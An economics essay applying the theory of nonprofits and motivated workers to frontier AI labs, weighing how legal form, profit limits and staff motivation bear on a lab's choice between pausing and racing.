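# The Economics of Mission-Driven Organizations, Applied to Frontier AI Labs

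## What makes an organization mission-driven, and which AI labs qualify

A mission-driven organization is one in which the people who control it or work for it value some outcome besides their own income and act on it. Many hospitals, universities and charities are mission-driven. Economists have studied such organizations for about fifty years, mostly to learn why they survive alongside ordinary firms and whether they behave differently. More recently, some frontier labs, the companies that train AI models at or near the limit of current capability, have described themselves in similar terms. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, both say they exist so that advanced AI will benefit humanity. Both also regard the technology as dangerous, so each will at some point have to choose between safety and speed. In the prospectus for its initial public offering, Anthropic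 told investors that AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", as Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction*.

A pause is a lab's decision to stop or delay training or releasing a more capable model for safety reasons. A delay caused by a chip shortage does not count, and a lab that pauses can keep selling its existing models. Racing means developing faster, or with less caution, than the lab would if it had no rivals, so a lab can avoid racing without ever pausing. Speed alone does not prove that a lab is racing, since it might hurry even without rivals, for instance because it expects its models to cure diseases.

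### A mission and a slogan

In economics, an organization has a mission when somebody with power over its decisions will give up income for some other outcome. Suppose a founder values the mission's success as much as $100 million of her own money, and a six-month delay would raise the probability of success by five percentage points. She should accept the delay as long as it costs her less than $5 million. If she owns 2% of the company, she reaches that limit when the delay lowers the company's value by $250 million. A founder who puts no value on the mission will refuse any delay that costs her money, even if she has published a mission statement on the company's website.

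Most of what a lab does is therefore no evidence about its mission. Customers dislike a model that makes things up, so even a lab that cares only about profit will work on the problem. The economist Luigi Zingales applied this reasoning to OpenAI in Chicago Booth Review's *Profit or Purpose?* (2025), a podcast about the company's plan to restructure. He argued that control by a charitable board gets in the investors' way only when a course of action is both very profitable and bad for humankind. Those are the cases where the public would want the board to keep control.

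A statement of purpose can also save an employer money. Rose Chan Loui, a specialist in nonprofit law at UCLA, said on the same podcast that Greg Brockman, one of OpenAI's founders, offered jobs to ten AI researchers early on at salaries well below what Google or Microsoft would have paid. She said nine accepted because they cared how AI would develop. The story is second-hand, but if it is right, the nine passed the economist's test, because they gave up income. OpenAI gave up nothing and saved on wages, so a founder with no interest in humanity's welfare could have made the same offers.

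In *Purpose and Nonprofit Enterprise*, the legal scholars Hwang and Lund (2025) try to explain why businesses controlled by charities do well without shareholders to watch the managers. They argue that a purpose can partly replace shareholders by giving managers a goal and motivating staff. If they are right, a purpose can make a company more valuable, so adopting one doesn't prove that the company is willing to sacrifice anything.

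### Where a mission can sit

An organization's mission can be written into its legal form, shared by its founders and staff, or declared in public statements. A legal form remains after the founders leave, but someone has to enforce it. Founders and staff who care about the mission pursue it without enforcement, but the organization loses that commitment when they leave. A public statement is not binding by itself, though it attracts recruits who believe it, and critics can quote it.

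An organization's legal form and its staff's preferences can conflict. In November 2023 the nonprofit board that controlled OpenAI used its legal power to dismiss the chief executive, Sam Altman. Most of the employees threatened to leave, and Altman came back. The employees got their way despite the board's legal power, but it is hard to say how much they were motivated by the mission and how much by their own shares.

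The nonprofit is one of three legal forms that matter for the labs. It may run a business, charge customers and pay high salaries, but it may not pay its surplus to the people who control it. Economists call this rule the non-distribution constraint. A nonprofit has no shareholders, and in the United States a state attorney general can remove directors who abandon its purpose.

OpenAI set up a capped-profit subsidiary in 2019, when donations no longer covered the cost of its research. The nonprofit controlled the subsidiary, and investors bought stakes in it with capped returns. The earliest investors could receive at most 100 times what they had put in, and anything beyond that belonged to the nonprofit. Zingales thought this cap was so high that it hardly limited anyone. OpenAI has since abandoned the arrangement.

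A public benefit corporation (PBC) is a for-profit company that may pay its shareholders as much as it earns. Its directors must balance shareholders' returns, the interests of people affected by the company's conduct, and a public benefit named in its charter. The law does not fix the weights, so the board decides them, as Alnoor Ebrahim, a scholar of nonprofit accountability at Tufts University, points out. Directors of a PBC who pause at the shareholders' expense can appeal to the charter, whereas directors of an ordinary company have to argue that the pause will benefit shareholders in the long run. Chan Loui's description of this aspirational duty as good PR therefore seems a little too dismissive.

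The five labs that this comparison covers stood as follows in December 2026.

| Lab | Legal form | Public benefit in its charter? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | PBC, still private; the nonprofit OpenAI Foundation appoints its board and held 26% of its stock in early 2026 | Yes |
| Anthropic | PBC, on Nasdaq since 19 November 2026; a trust has the power to elect most of its board | Yes |
| Google DeepMind | Part of Alphabet, an ordinary listed company | No |
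| Meta | Ordinary listed company | No |
| xAI | Part of SpaceX, an ordinary listed company | No |

The entry for xAI has changed most often. Elon Musk founded it in 2023 as a PBC in Nevada, and it gave up that status in May 2024, according to MediaPost's *xAI Quietly Rescinds 'Public Benefit Corp' In Nevada*. SpaceX, Musk's rocket company, acquired xAI in February 2026 and renamed it SpaceXAI in July (Moon, 2026, *xAI is now officially known as SpaceXAI*). In October, Musk said the name would change again, to SpaceXSI, according to *Elon Musk rebrands SpaceXAI following Trump directive* (Chu, 2026). SpaceX's directors are not now bound to any public benefit. But SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) put Musk's share of the votes after its listing at about 82%, so the company could still pursue a mission if Musk wanted it to.

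A charity's control of a company does not determine which of the company's activities the mission affects, either. Hwang and Lund's examples include the Danish brewer Carlsberg, whose controlling foundation spends its dividends on scientific research. That arrangement does not require Carlsberg to brew differently. Similarly, a lab whose mission consisted of giving away its profits would have a reason to increase them but none to pause development.

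Of the five labs, only OpenAI and Anthropic qualify as mission-driven by legal form. The test of income given up is harder to apply, because it needs a case in which the mission cost the lab money. Anthropic has at least one. It refused to allow the US government every lawful use of its models, which would have included mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. In February 2026 President Trump said he had told federal agencies to stop using its technology, and Nolan reports that Anthropic now warns investors that customers may delay or forgo purchases because of the dispute. This case concerns how customers use a model, so it doesn't show whether Anthropic would delay building one. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026) concluded in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a close reading of the prospectus, that the company was playing down its willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

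### Building safely and preventing harm

The wording of a mission matters most when a lab is deciding whether to build AI at all. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) gives the company's public benefit as the "responsible development and maintenance of advanced AI" for the long-term good of humanity. Because development is part of that purpose, Anthropic would serve it badly if it never trained another model.

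OpenAI's mission is "to ensure that artificial general intelligence benefits all of humanity", where artificial general intelligence (AGI) means, roughly, AI that can do most intellectual work at least as well as people. In earlier tax filings, OpenAI said it aimed to build AI that "safely benefits humanity, unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". Ebrahim noticed that OpenAI dropped "safely" in the filing for 2024, and takes this as a sign that it now ranks profit above safety. This is weak evidence, because OpenAI's 2018 charter already stated the mission in the newer words. OpenAI also removed the word "build". Under a literal reading of the new wording, it could fulfil its mission by helping somebody else develop AGI, or by keeping out of the way. Zingales reads the charter as calling for OpenAI to join forces with another group that seems likely to develop AGI first.

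Chan Loui recalled a remark by Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, that shutting the company down might be the right thing to do given such a purpose. Bethany McLean, the podcast's other host, objected that this would achieve nothing, because other companies would carry on and OpenAI's disappearance would be "a blip". Her objection is a version of the replacement argument, the claim that abstaining achieves nothing, or does harm, because someone less careful will step in.

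The two missions can lead to different decisions, as a hypothetical example shows. Suppose the chance of an AI disaster is 4% if a lab that is more careful than any of its rivals stays out of the field. If the lab enters and takes customers and researchers from a careless competitor, the risk might fall to 3%. If its entry alarms the competitors and they all cut their testing short, the risk might rise to 5%. In both cases the staff can truthfully say that they built their own model safely. People whose mission was to prevent harm would build only in the first case, and to know which case they were in, they would have to predict how the rivals would respond.

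The same difference applies once a lab has started building. A lab that wants to build safely should hold back a model until it is safe, while a lab that wants to prevent harm should do so only if the delay lowers the total risk, including the risk from what rivals release in the meantime.

### What a pause costs

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.8 billion, 45% more than in the previous quarter, with an adjusted operating margin of 11%, according to Mowshowitz. A pause would leave the existing models on sale, so it would mainly put revenue growth at risk. If revenue had stayed at the second quarter's level, Anthropic would have taken in about $5 billion less over the three months. A short pause would have cost less than that, because models already on the market would have brought in some of the growth anyway. But customers seem to notice within months when a lab falls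 behind. Growth of 45% was slow by Anthropic's standards, and Mowshowitz attributes part of the slowdown to models that compared poorly with the competition.

Anthropic would still have to pay its computing bills during a pause. Hoffman, Gold and Goswami (2026), in *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses*, found $417 billion of future leases for computing power and infrastructure in the prospectus, and Mowshowitz puts Anthropic's total compute commitments at roughly $800 billion. One of the contracts is with SpaceX, the parent company of its rival xAI. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, according to a passage of SpaceX's prospectus that a reader copied into a forum thread (cachecow, in *SpaceX S-1*). Anthropic could use some of the idle machines to serve customers or do safety research. It also would not soon run out of money. Mowshowitz counts $131 billion on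 hand before the stock sale, enough to cover more than two years of costs at the third quarter's rate with no revenue, although those costs are rising.

The value of a lab's competitive position is harder to estimate. As Mowshowitz reads it, Anthropic plans to have its models do more and more of the work of building their successors, and expects to lose to its rivals if it fails at this. If each advance speeds up the next in this way, a lab that loses three months may end up more than three months behind. A lab with a safety mission may also value its lead for the sake of that mission, because governments and other labs pay more attention to a company at the frontier. It would then count a delay as a loss to safety as well as to profit.

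Staff bear some of the financial cost of a pause. Anthropic's employees could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *‘An important barometer for investors’ AI appetite’* (Dina, 2026). The value of the other 90% still depended on the later share price, which a long pause would probably lower. Researchers who want to work on the most capable models can also leave for a lab that has not paused. But people who took lower pay for the sake of safety may leave a lab that refuses to pause.

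Investor confidence also matters, because investors' money buys the computing power. Axios' *Anthropic IPO storylines to watch* (2026) suggested in June that Anthropic's status as a PBC could lead some investors to discount the stock. Buyers did not seem much deterred in November. Anthropic raised a record $81.3 billion at $83 a share, and the shares opened at $111.50 before slipping to about $95 that afternoon, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Nobody can observe what an ordinary company with the same business would have fetched, so there may still be a modest discount. Those buyers also had not yet seen Anthropic give up a large profit for its mission. ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) predicted that the new pressure for profits would test its commitment to that mission.

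There are three views of how a mission affects a lab that faces these costs. The first is that it makes the lab more cautious, because people who gain little from extra profit, or who care about the outcome for its own sake, are more willing to pause than ordinary owners would be. The second is that it encourages the lab to race, because people who believe their lab is safer than its rivals will think the world is better off if it stays ahead. The third, sceptical view is that the mission loses its influence as the lab grows and takes commercial capital, until nobody with the power to pause is still willing to bear the costs.

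## The view that limits on profit make a lab more cautious

A lab's leaders lose less from a pause if the law, or their own promise, stops them from keeping the profits. This is half of the case that a mission makes a lab cautious. The other half concerns staff who care about the outcome for its own sake. The argument about profits began as an attempt to explain why so many hospitals, colleges and nursing homes are nonprofits.

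### Buyers who cannot judge quality

The legal scholar Henry Hansmann gave the best-known explanation in *The Role of Nonprofit Enterprise* (1980). As Hwang and Lund summarize it, ordinary markets work well when buyers can compare products, strike a clear bargain and check that the seller has kept it. Hansmann used the term contract failure for cases where these conditions break down. Nursing homes were one of his main examples. Many residents are too frail to judge their care, complain about it or move elsewhere, and often an insurer pays the bill. An owner can keep the money saved by hiring fewer nurses, but a nonprofit's managers cannot pay it to themselves, so families have some reason to trust them more. Hansmann accepted that nonprofits might waste more money, but he thought the protection was sometimes worth it.

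For-profit nursing homes apparently gave patients more sedatives than nonprofit ones did. *Not-for-profit entrepreneurs* (Glaeser and Shleifer, 2001) takes this example from the economist Burton Weisbrod. Sedatives are a cheap way to keep patients calm, and a visiting relative could easily mistake the calm for good care.

Part of AI safety is noncontractible quality, meaning quality that buyers value but cannot specify and enforce in a contract. A business that buys access to a model can write the price, the hours of service and how the lab handles its data into a contract, and sue if the lab breaks it. But it would struggle to enforce a clause requiring the lab to test long enough to find out whether the model deceives its users. The lab decides how much to test after many of its customers have signed up, and a poorly tested model may look fine in everyday use.

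But the people a model harms are often not its buyers. If a criminal uses a model to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital may never have dealt with the lab. Ellman's *Another Theory of Nonprofit Corporations* (1982) argues that contract failure explains nonprofits that serve donors much better than those that serve customers. A donor pays for something that a stranger receives, and can rarely check that it arrived. The bystanders of AI resemble the strangers a charity helps, but a customer who pays for a chatbot is not paying on their behalf. OpenAI's early donors came closer to doing so.

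### The founder's choice of quality

Glaeser and Shleifer turned Hansmann's idea into a small model. A founder picks a legal form, sells one unit of a product and collects the price. She chooses the product's quality, q, only after being paid. Quality costs c(q) in cash, and each extra unit of quality costs more than the one before. The customer may see that the product is shoddy but cannot prove it in court.

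The founder also suffers a non-monetary loss of b for each unit of missing quality, whether because she cares about her customers or because she dislikes having a bad name. In a for-profit firm she keeps the surplus as income, but in a nonprofit she can enjoy it only as perquisites, such as better offices, longer holidays or lighter work. She values a dollar of perquisites at d, which is less than 1 because she would rather have the cash.

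A for-profit founder raises quality, q, until the cash cost of one more unit, c'(q), equals its value to her, b. In a nonprofit, each dollar saved is worth only d to her, so she sets d × c'(q) = b, or c'(q) = b/d. Since d is below 1, she chooses higher quality. For example, if the total cost is c(q) = q²/2, then c'(q) = q, and with b = 1 and d = 0.5, quality is 1 in the for-profit and 2 in the nonprofit.

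The nonprofit founder has what economists call soft incentives, meaning she gains little personally from raising profit. A limit on profit multiplies the concern for quality she already has but does not create one. If she had no such concern (b = 0), she would choose a quality of zero under either legal form. A limit would therefore not make a lab more cautious if its leaders cared about neither safety nor their reputation for it.

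*Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* (2026), an article in the *American Business Law Journal*, disputes even the multiplication by d in Glaeser and Shleifer's model. It concludes that nonprofit and for-profit managers will both cheat, because a manager who cannot take profits can still take leisure, and a poor product usually requires less work as well as less money. The factor d discounts the money that quality costs but not the effort it takes. The objection is therefore stronger for tedious safety testing than for a pause, which would cost a lab's leaders a great deal of money but require little effort. But d doesn't discount fame either, so a founder who wants to be remembered for building the first superhuman AI would want it just as badly in a nonprofit.

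### Why a selfish founder might choose a nonprofit

Glaeser and Shleifer show that a founder can gain by giving up the right to profits. Suppose customers would pay $6 million for a product of quality 2 and $3 million for one of quality 1. A for-profit founder would like to promise quality 2 and collect the $6 million, but once paid, she would save $1.5 million by cutting quality to 1 and lose only $1 million in reputation. Customers foresee this and pay $3 million. In a nonprofit, the same cut would give her perquisites worth only $0.75 million to her, which is less than the loss in reputation, so she delivers quality 2 and customers can believe her promise.

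After subtracting the cost of production, and the loss of reputation where quality is 1, the founder ends up with the following amounts.

| What customers would pay for quality 2 and quality 1 | Founder's gain, for-profit | Founder's gain, nonprofit | Her choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| $6 million and $3 million | $1.5 million | $2 million | Nonprofit |
| $10 million and $7 million | $5.5 million | $4 million | For-profit |
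| $6 million for either | $4.5 million | $2 million | For-profit |

A founder who cares only about money and reputation thus chooses the nonprofit form when customers pay enough extra for quality and the business is not too profitable. The legal form alone therefore does not prove a mission. Glaeser and Shleifer suggest that it might still signal one, because founders who care more about quality usually find the form more attractive. *Rethinking the contract‐failure theory* rejects this too, arguing that an untrustworthy and inefficient provider gives up even less by becoming a nonprofit. The form is certainly weak evidence when the founder had little profit to give up at the time, as with OpenAI in 2015, when it had nothing to sell.

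The second row of the table matters most for AI. Customers in that row still pay $3 million more for the better product, yet the founder now prefers to be for-profit, because as a nonprofit she would have to take a large surplus in a form she values at half its worth. Glaeser and Shleifer conclude that a very profitable firm is unlikely to be a nonprofit. OpenAI's history fits this conclusion, although its leaders had another reason to change its form. The company needed investors' money, whereas the founder in the model never has to raise any.

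Glaeser and Shleifer consider a nonprofit whose founder values each additional perk less than the last. After the first few million dollars' worth, the founder hardly cares about the next dollar and lets it go towards quality. Donations therefore improve quality at the nonprofit, whereas a for-profit owner would pocket them. By the same logic, a profit limit should increase caution most at an enormously rich lab, but the founders of such a lab would also gain most from escaping the limit.

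### What lowers d in an AI lab

Glaeser and Shleifer had schools, theatres and hospitals in mind, so any value of d for an AI lab is an extrapolation. The founder in the earlier example valued the benefit of a six-month delay to the mission at $5 million. If the delay takes $8 million off the value of her shares, she refuses it. But if she has promised to give away 80% of her wealth (Anthropic's founders have made pledges of this kind) and values a dollar given away half as much as a dollar kept, her d is 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. She then feels the $8 million loss as $4.8 million and accepts the delay.

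People who make such pledges tend to care about the causes they give to, which weakens the effect. If she valued a donated dollar as much as one of her own, d would be 1 and she would refuse the delay, perhaps because the $8 million could buy malaria nets.

A profit cap takes nothing from an investor until the investor reaches it, but it could discourage racing long before then. Under OpenAI's old structure, Microsoft could recover the $13 billion it had invested and then collect $92 billion in profits, according to a source that Hwang and Lund cite. Any profit beyond that was worth nothing to Microsoft. Suppose an investor who may receive at most $92 billion must choose between a certain $50 billion and a 10% chance of $1 trillion. The gamble is worth $100 billion on average without the cap but only $9.2 billion with it, so the investor would prefer the lab to take the safer option.

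When employees can sell their shares, d moves back towards 1. Employees of a nonprofit benefit from its growth only through salary and working conditions, while employees with stock in a listed company can sell it when its value rises and spend the money as they like. The more freely a lab's staff can sell their shares, the more their position resembles that of the listed company's employees, though a pledge still lowers d for anyone who has made one.

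In a lab, d may also be high for a reason unrelated to shares. Glaeser and Shleifer count money for research among the perquisites that doctors want from a nonprofit hospital, and many AI researchers similarly want computing power. If a lab may not distribute its surplus, its leaders might spend it on training a bigger model and enjoy that as much as the cash. The non-distribution constraint would then hardly slow them down.

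As PBCs, neither OpenAI nor Anthropic is now under that constraint. Only partial limits remain. The profits on the OpenAI Foundation's stake cannot go to the people who run the foundation, although they may still want more money for its grants. Some founders have made pledges. Some of the people who choose or sit on the boards own no shares, which Glaeser and Shleifer would expect to help. They observe that nonprofits often fill their boards with donors or with people who don't value perks.

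### Who watches the managers

The founder in the model owns the whole firm and answers to nobody. A chief executive who owns 2% of an ordinary company receives two cents of each dollar of profit, so her d is only 0.02. In the model, that would make her extremely cautious. But executives of listed companies usually pursue profit actively, because shareholders pay them in stock, elect the directors who can dismiss them, and sometimes sue. A lab's legal form can therefore soften its leaders' incentives only if it also restrains the shareholders.

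A nonprofit has no shareholders to stop its managers from idling or overpaying themselves, and state attorneys general rarely have the resources to do it. Hwang and Lund begin with this problem, and they do not think contract failure explains how nonprofits overcome it. They point to businesses whose customers can judge the product. A foundation owns 99.9% of Mahle, a German maker of car parts, and a trust holds most of the votes in the chocolate company Hershey. They add that even in education and health care, which Hansmann's theory covers, parents can now look up college rankings, and patients choose a hospital for its location, its doctors and the insurance it accepts. These examples show that a nonprofit owner can succeed without contract failure, but not that the legal form is useless where buyers cannot judge the product, and only 1,214 of the 6,093 hospitals in the United States are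 for-profit.

Hwang and Lund propose a rival account, purposeful enterprise theory, in which a purpose partly replaces shareholders. A purpose helps managers settle trade-offs and gives employees, members and donors a standard to hold managers to. The clothing company Patagonia, whose stated purpose is to save the planet, has been expanding its repair and second-hand business even though its managers expect this to reduce sales of new clothes. Hwang and Lund think that a purpose works only if staff believe in it, and that staff believe in it when they see the company give up profit. Nonprofits start with an advantage because they cannot distribute profits at all.

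The two accounts lead to different expectations about a pause. In Glaeser and Shleifer's model the founder values quality, so weaker financial incentives always produce more of it. Hwang and Lund's theory applies to any purpose. If a lab's purpose is to develop advanced AI responsibly, managers who follow it faithfully will develop advanced AI, and might do so faster than managers who were only after money. There is some evidence that a nonprofit owner need not make a company less ambitious. Hwang and Lund cite work by Hansmann and Steen Thomsen showing that Danish companies owned by foundations perform about as well as those owned by investors. One would expect the foundation-owned companies to earn less if limits on profit had greatly weakened their incentives.

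OpenAI's crisis of November 2023 is the closest thing to a test of this view at an AI lab. Most of the directors who dismissed Sam Altman held no equity in the business, so their d was close to zero. When executives protested that the board could not let the company die, one director replied that the company's destruction could be consistent with the mission. Hwang and Lund consider the dismissal unthinkable in a typical corporation, which supports the idea that people without a financial stake are freer to sacrifice profit. However, they attribute the decision to bruised egos, and the board said it dismissed Altman for a lack of candor, so the episode is poor evidence that such people use their freedom for safety.

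About 730 of the 770 employees then threatened to leave. Hwang and Lund see this as staff enforcing the mission against a misguided board. Another explanation is that OpenAI had capped its investors' profits and limited its directors' financial interests but had given its employees equity, and the employees turned out to have more power than either group. Microsoft had no formal power over the board, but it made the threat believable by offering jobs to everyone who wanted to follow Altman.

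### Rivals, bystanders and who pays for trust

Nobody in Glaeser and Shleifer's model can be hurt by another firm's product. That is reasonable for nursing homes, because a careless home does not endanger the residents of a good one, but a careless AI lab might endanger everyone. Suppose the founder cares about the world's safety, and each unit of her own caution drives some customers to a reckless rival, causing harm that she values at r. The net value of her caution is then b − r, and she sets c'(q) = (b − r)/d. With b = 1 and r = 0.4, quality falls from 1 to 0.6 in the for-profit and from 2 to 1.2 in the nonprofit, so the nonprofit is still more cautious.

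If r is 1.2, she believes that her caution makes the world more dangerous. As a for-profit owner, she would give up to $0.20 of profit to avoid one dollar's worth of caution, valued at b. As the head of a nonprofit, with d at 0.5, she would give up to $0.40. Soft incentives make her more willing to spend money on her convictions, including the conviction that she should hurry.

The model also depends on customers who pay more for a seller they trust. Glaeser and Shleifer expect nonprofits where sellers can cut quality after the sale, founders are public-spirited, profits are modest or donations important, and customers or employees cannot easily switch. OpenAI and Anthropic meet the first two conditions but hardly meet the others, since the possible profits are vast and a business can move to a competitor's model within months. Outside grading may also protect buyers better than the seller's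 legal form does. Diamond merchants, for example, are for-profit, and their customers rely on a nonprofit, the Gemological Institute of America, to grade the stones. An outside body with reliable tests could do the same for AI models.

Certification of that kind would protect bystanders only if somebody insisted on it, because customers have little reason to pay for the safety of strangers. In the last row of the table, which describes this situation, customers pay $6 million whatever the quality, and a selfish founder has no use for a limit on her profits. More surprisingly, an altruistic founder has no use for one either, since she can run a for-profit and choose whatever quality she thinks right. She would want the limit only to bind somebody else, such as her successors, or to bind herself in ten years' time if she fears that wealth will change her. Similarly, Hansmann and Thomsen suggest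 that founders who leave their companies to foundations do so because they want their control to last "beyond the grave".

Employees, as well as customers, can reward a founder for being trustworthy. Glaeser and Shleifer note that employees may invest more in skills specific to a nonprofit, because its managers have less to gain from later cutting employees' pay. Researchers who care about bystanders might likewise accept lower salaries from a lab whose leaders cannot profit from cutting corners, as nine reportedly did when OpenAI was new. They would in effect be paying for safety that customers ignore, and the lower salaries could make a limit on profit worth adopting even for a founder who cared only about money.

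## The view that staff who share the mission make caution affordable

A lab that wants to pause has to keep its researchers during the pause, and this costs less if they care about safety themselves. The nine people who reportedly joined OpenAI for less money were what economists call motivated agents, workers who gain something from the mission's success as well as from their pay. A worker's mission payoff is how much that success is worth to her in money. *Competition and Incentives with Motivated Agents* (Besley and Ghatak, 2005) sets out the standard model and deals mainly with schools, nonprofits and government offices.

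### How a mission replaces part of a bonus

In the model, an employer has a project that will succeed or fail. The worker chooses her effort, e, which is also the probability of success. Effort lowers her payoff by e²/2. The employer cannot observe effort, so it pays her a small fixed wage and adds a bonus, b, if the project succeeds. It cannot fine her for failure, because she has no savings. Success is worth π to the employer. To the worker it is worth the bonus plus her mission payoff, θ.

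The worker's expected gain, apart from the fixed wage, is e(b + θ) − e²/2. Each extra unit of effort brings her b + θ, but the burden of that unit is e, so she works until e = b + θ. A dollar of mission payoff, which the employer does not have to pay, therefore raises her effort as much as a dollar of bonus.

The employer keeps π − b if the project succeeds, so it chooses the bonus that maximizes (b + θ)(π − b). A bigger bonus makes success more likely but leaves the employer less from each success. These effects balance where π − b = b + θ, which gives b = (π − θ)/2. The formula applies when θ is below π and the worker has no outside option good enough to force the employer to pay more. If θ is above π, and the outside option still does not force higher pay, the employer pays no bonus.

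The following results are for π = 0.6.

| Worker | Mission payoff | Bonus | Effort (chance of success) | Employer's expected gain, before the fixed wage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shares the employer's mission | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Prefers a somewhat different mission | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.4 | 0.16 |
| Cares only about money | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.09 |

In Besley and Ghatak's model, the worker with the smallest bonus works hardest, even though a bigger bonus would make any given worker try harder. They therefore predict that mission-driven organizations with low bonuses will tend to be more productive. They cite studies of American hospitals in which for-profits relied more on performance bonuses for managers than nonprofits did. This fits the model, but the ban on distributing profits gives nonprofits another reason to avoid such bonuses.

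Small bonuses could make a lab safer for a reason the model leaves out. Besley and Ghatak (2003) point out in *Incentives, Choice, and Accountability in the Provision of Public Services* that a teacher whose pay depends on test scores will spend less time encouraging curiosity. Similarly, researchers with a bonus for benchmark scores or punctual releases would have less reason to look for dangerous behaviour that nobody has asked them to find. If they would work hard anyway, the lab doesn't need to offer the bonus.

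### Matching, and why it slows change

People who care about one mission may be indifferent to another. A doctor who believes in one method of treatment will work harder at a hospital that uses it. Besley and Ghatak show that workers and employers with the same mission should end up together, because a mismatched worker and an employer who shares her mission can always make a deal that leaves both better off. This matching of workers to employers by their values is called sorting. In the table, an employer's expected gain rises from 0.16 to 0.25 when it replaces a worker who prefers another mission with one who shares its own.

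Safety-minded researchers should therefore gather at labs whose leaders share their concern, which should make those labs more productive. But the other labs would then have fewer people who might object to a rushed release. This problem does not arise in Besley and Ghatak's model, where no organization's project can harm another's.

If leaders and staff disagree, the employer can offer a compromise on the mission instead of more money. Suppose a chief executive wants two months of safety testing before each release and her researchers want six. In Besley and Ghatak's example, where both sides dislike departures from their ideal equally, she does best by agreeing to four. The researchers then work harder for a smaller bonus, which more than makes up for the extra delay. She has to make a binding commitment to four months before she hires them, or she will go back to two once they have joined.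 Besley and Ghatak suggest that a board of trustees can protect staff against such mission drift.

Besley and Ghatak also warn that matching can entrench "bureaucratic conservatism and resistance to innovations", and their 2003 article calls such organizations "conservative and slow moving". The employer's expected gain in the model is (π + θ)²/4, so it should accept a change only if the change raises the sum of π and θ. If a faster release schedule would raise π from 0.6 to 0.7 but dismay the staff, lowering θ from 0.4 to 0.2, the expected gain would fall from 0.25 to about 0.20, and the employer should refuse. A firm whose workers cared only about money would adopt the same schedule.

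Staff resistance is usually a fault in a school, but in an AI lab it could prevent a reckless decision. Staff resist any departure from the mission they signed up for, though. If they joined to develop advanced AI responsibly, a year in which the lab trains nothing new might lower θ as much as a rushed release would.

### Keeping staff through a pause

Applying Besley and Ghatak's argument to a pause is an inference, since they do not discuss pauses. A lab might have 1,000 researchers, each of whom could earn $2 million a year at a rival they regard as careless. If each values working for a careful lab at $500,000 a year, the lab can keep them through a pause by paying each $1.5 million a year. If it releases a model they think is dangerous, it has to pay each of them $2 million or lose them. Keeping them all would add $500 million a year to its payroll. Even a chief executive who cared only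 about profit would hold the model back if releasing it early would bring in less than that.

Now suppose the researchers put the same value on being first with a powerful model. The lab can then keep them for $1.5 million each while it races, but has to pay them $2 million each during a pause. Their devotion to the mission makes the pause $500 million a year more expensive.

Besley and Ghatak's formulas apply equally to both groups. If the project is to finish a powerful model before anyone else does, a worker who shares that aim raises the chance of success from 0.3 to 0.5, for a third of the bonus. The employer's expected gain rises from 0.09 to 0.25, so the lab would lose almost three times as much by cancelling the project. Whether idealistic staff make a lab more cautious therefore depends on whether they would still feel they were serving the mission while the lab waited.

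Researchers may also want to stay at the frontier because of the colleagues they have there. The Toulouse School of Economics describes a model in which an organization becomes more attractive as it hires more "star" employees. In such a labour market, a few prominent departures during a pause could prompt others to leave, including people who agreed with pausing.

### Recruits who carry a practice to other labs

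Safety-minded researchers might influence labs they never join. Anthropic uses the term "race to the top" for competition that pushes rival labs to adopt safer practices, and *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) explains how recruiting helps drive it. Amodei, the company's chief executive, writes that many of its recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice, X. He asks candidates who accept an offer to tell the companies they turned down that X was the reason. Once a few have done this, he says, those companies almost always become much more interested in X. Customers and the media sometimes have a similar effect.

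The mechanism works even without goodwill from the rival. If a rival loses 20 recruits a year because it lacks a certain practice, and each would have been worth $5 million more to it than the next-best candidate, it should be willing to spend up to $100 million a year on that practice. It would not agree to a pause costing $2 billion to win over the same 20 people. Competition for recruits should therefore spread cheap practices much more easily than pauses. It should also favour practices that candidates can see. They can easily read a published safety policy, but they can hardly tell whether the testing team has the power to stop a launch.

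Amodei is well placed to observe all this, but he has an interest in the conclusion, and nobody else can check how often the mechanism has worked because he doesn't say what X is. *Workers' Motivation and Quality of Services in Mission-Driven Sectors* (Barigozzi, Canta and Cremer, 2025), whose main example is nursing homes, offers some theoretical support for it. In the paper's model, two firms that care only about profit decide whether to adopt a mission, which raises the cost of each unit of service but attracts motivated staff, who provide a better service. Broadly, both firms adopt the mission if it is cheap and staff value it highly, neither does if it is expensive and staff hardly care, and only one does in between.

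When both firms in this model adopt the mission, each earns the same profit as if neither had. Customers bear the extra cost and get better service, and neither firm keeps an advantage over the other. A lab that wanted to stay ahead in recruiting would then need to introduce another safe practice, which is roughly what a race to the top requires. But nursing homes also gain because residents value better care, and labs would get no such benefit from a practice that protects only bystanders.

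Amodei says the race to the top does not mean hurrying to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he acknowledges a tension, because the strategy works best for the leading company, which has more influence over the others, and "being ahead also accelerates the field". He thinks the strategy still works to some extent from behind. A lab that paused alone and fell back would therefore lose some, but not all, of its influence over its rivals.

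### Hiring when nobody can see who is sincere

Besley and Ghatak assume that employers can tell who is motivated, but a candidate can read what a lab's website says about safety and repeat it in an interview. *Signaling and Screening of Workers' Motivation* (Delfgaauw and Dur, 2002) examines an employer that has one vacancy and cannot see how much each applicant cares about the work. A higher wage makes it more likely that somebody suitable will apply, but it also attracts people who care less.

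For example, suppose four equally able researchers could each earn $2 million a year elsewhere, and they value working on a lab's mission at nothing, $300,000, $600,000 and $900,000 a year. If the lab offers $1.2 million, only the researcher who values the mission most is willing to join. At $1.5 million, the two who value it most are willing, and they value it at $750,000 on average. At $2 million, all four are willing, and the average falls to $450,000. Low pay therefore selects for people who care more about the mission, but it also leaves fewer candidates, so the lab may not fill the job if those few don't hear about it.

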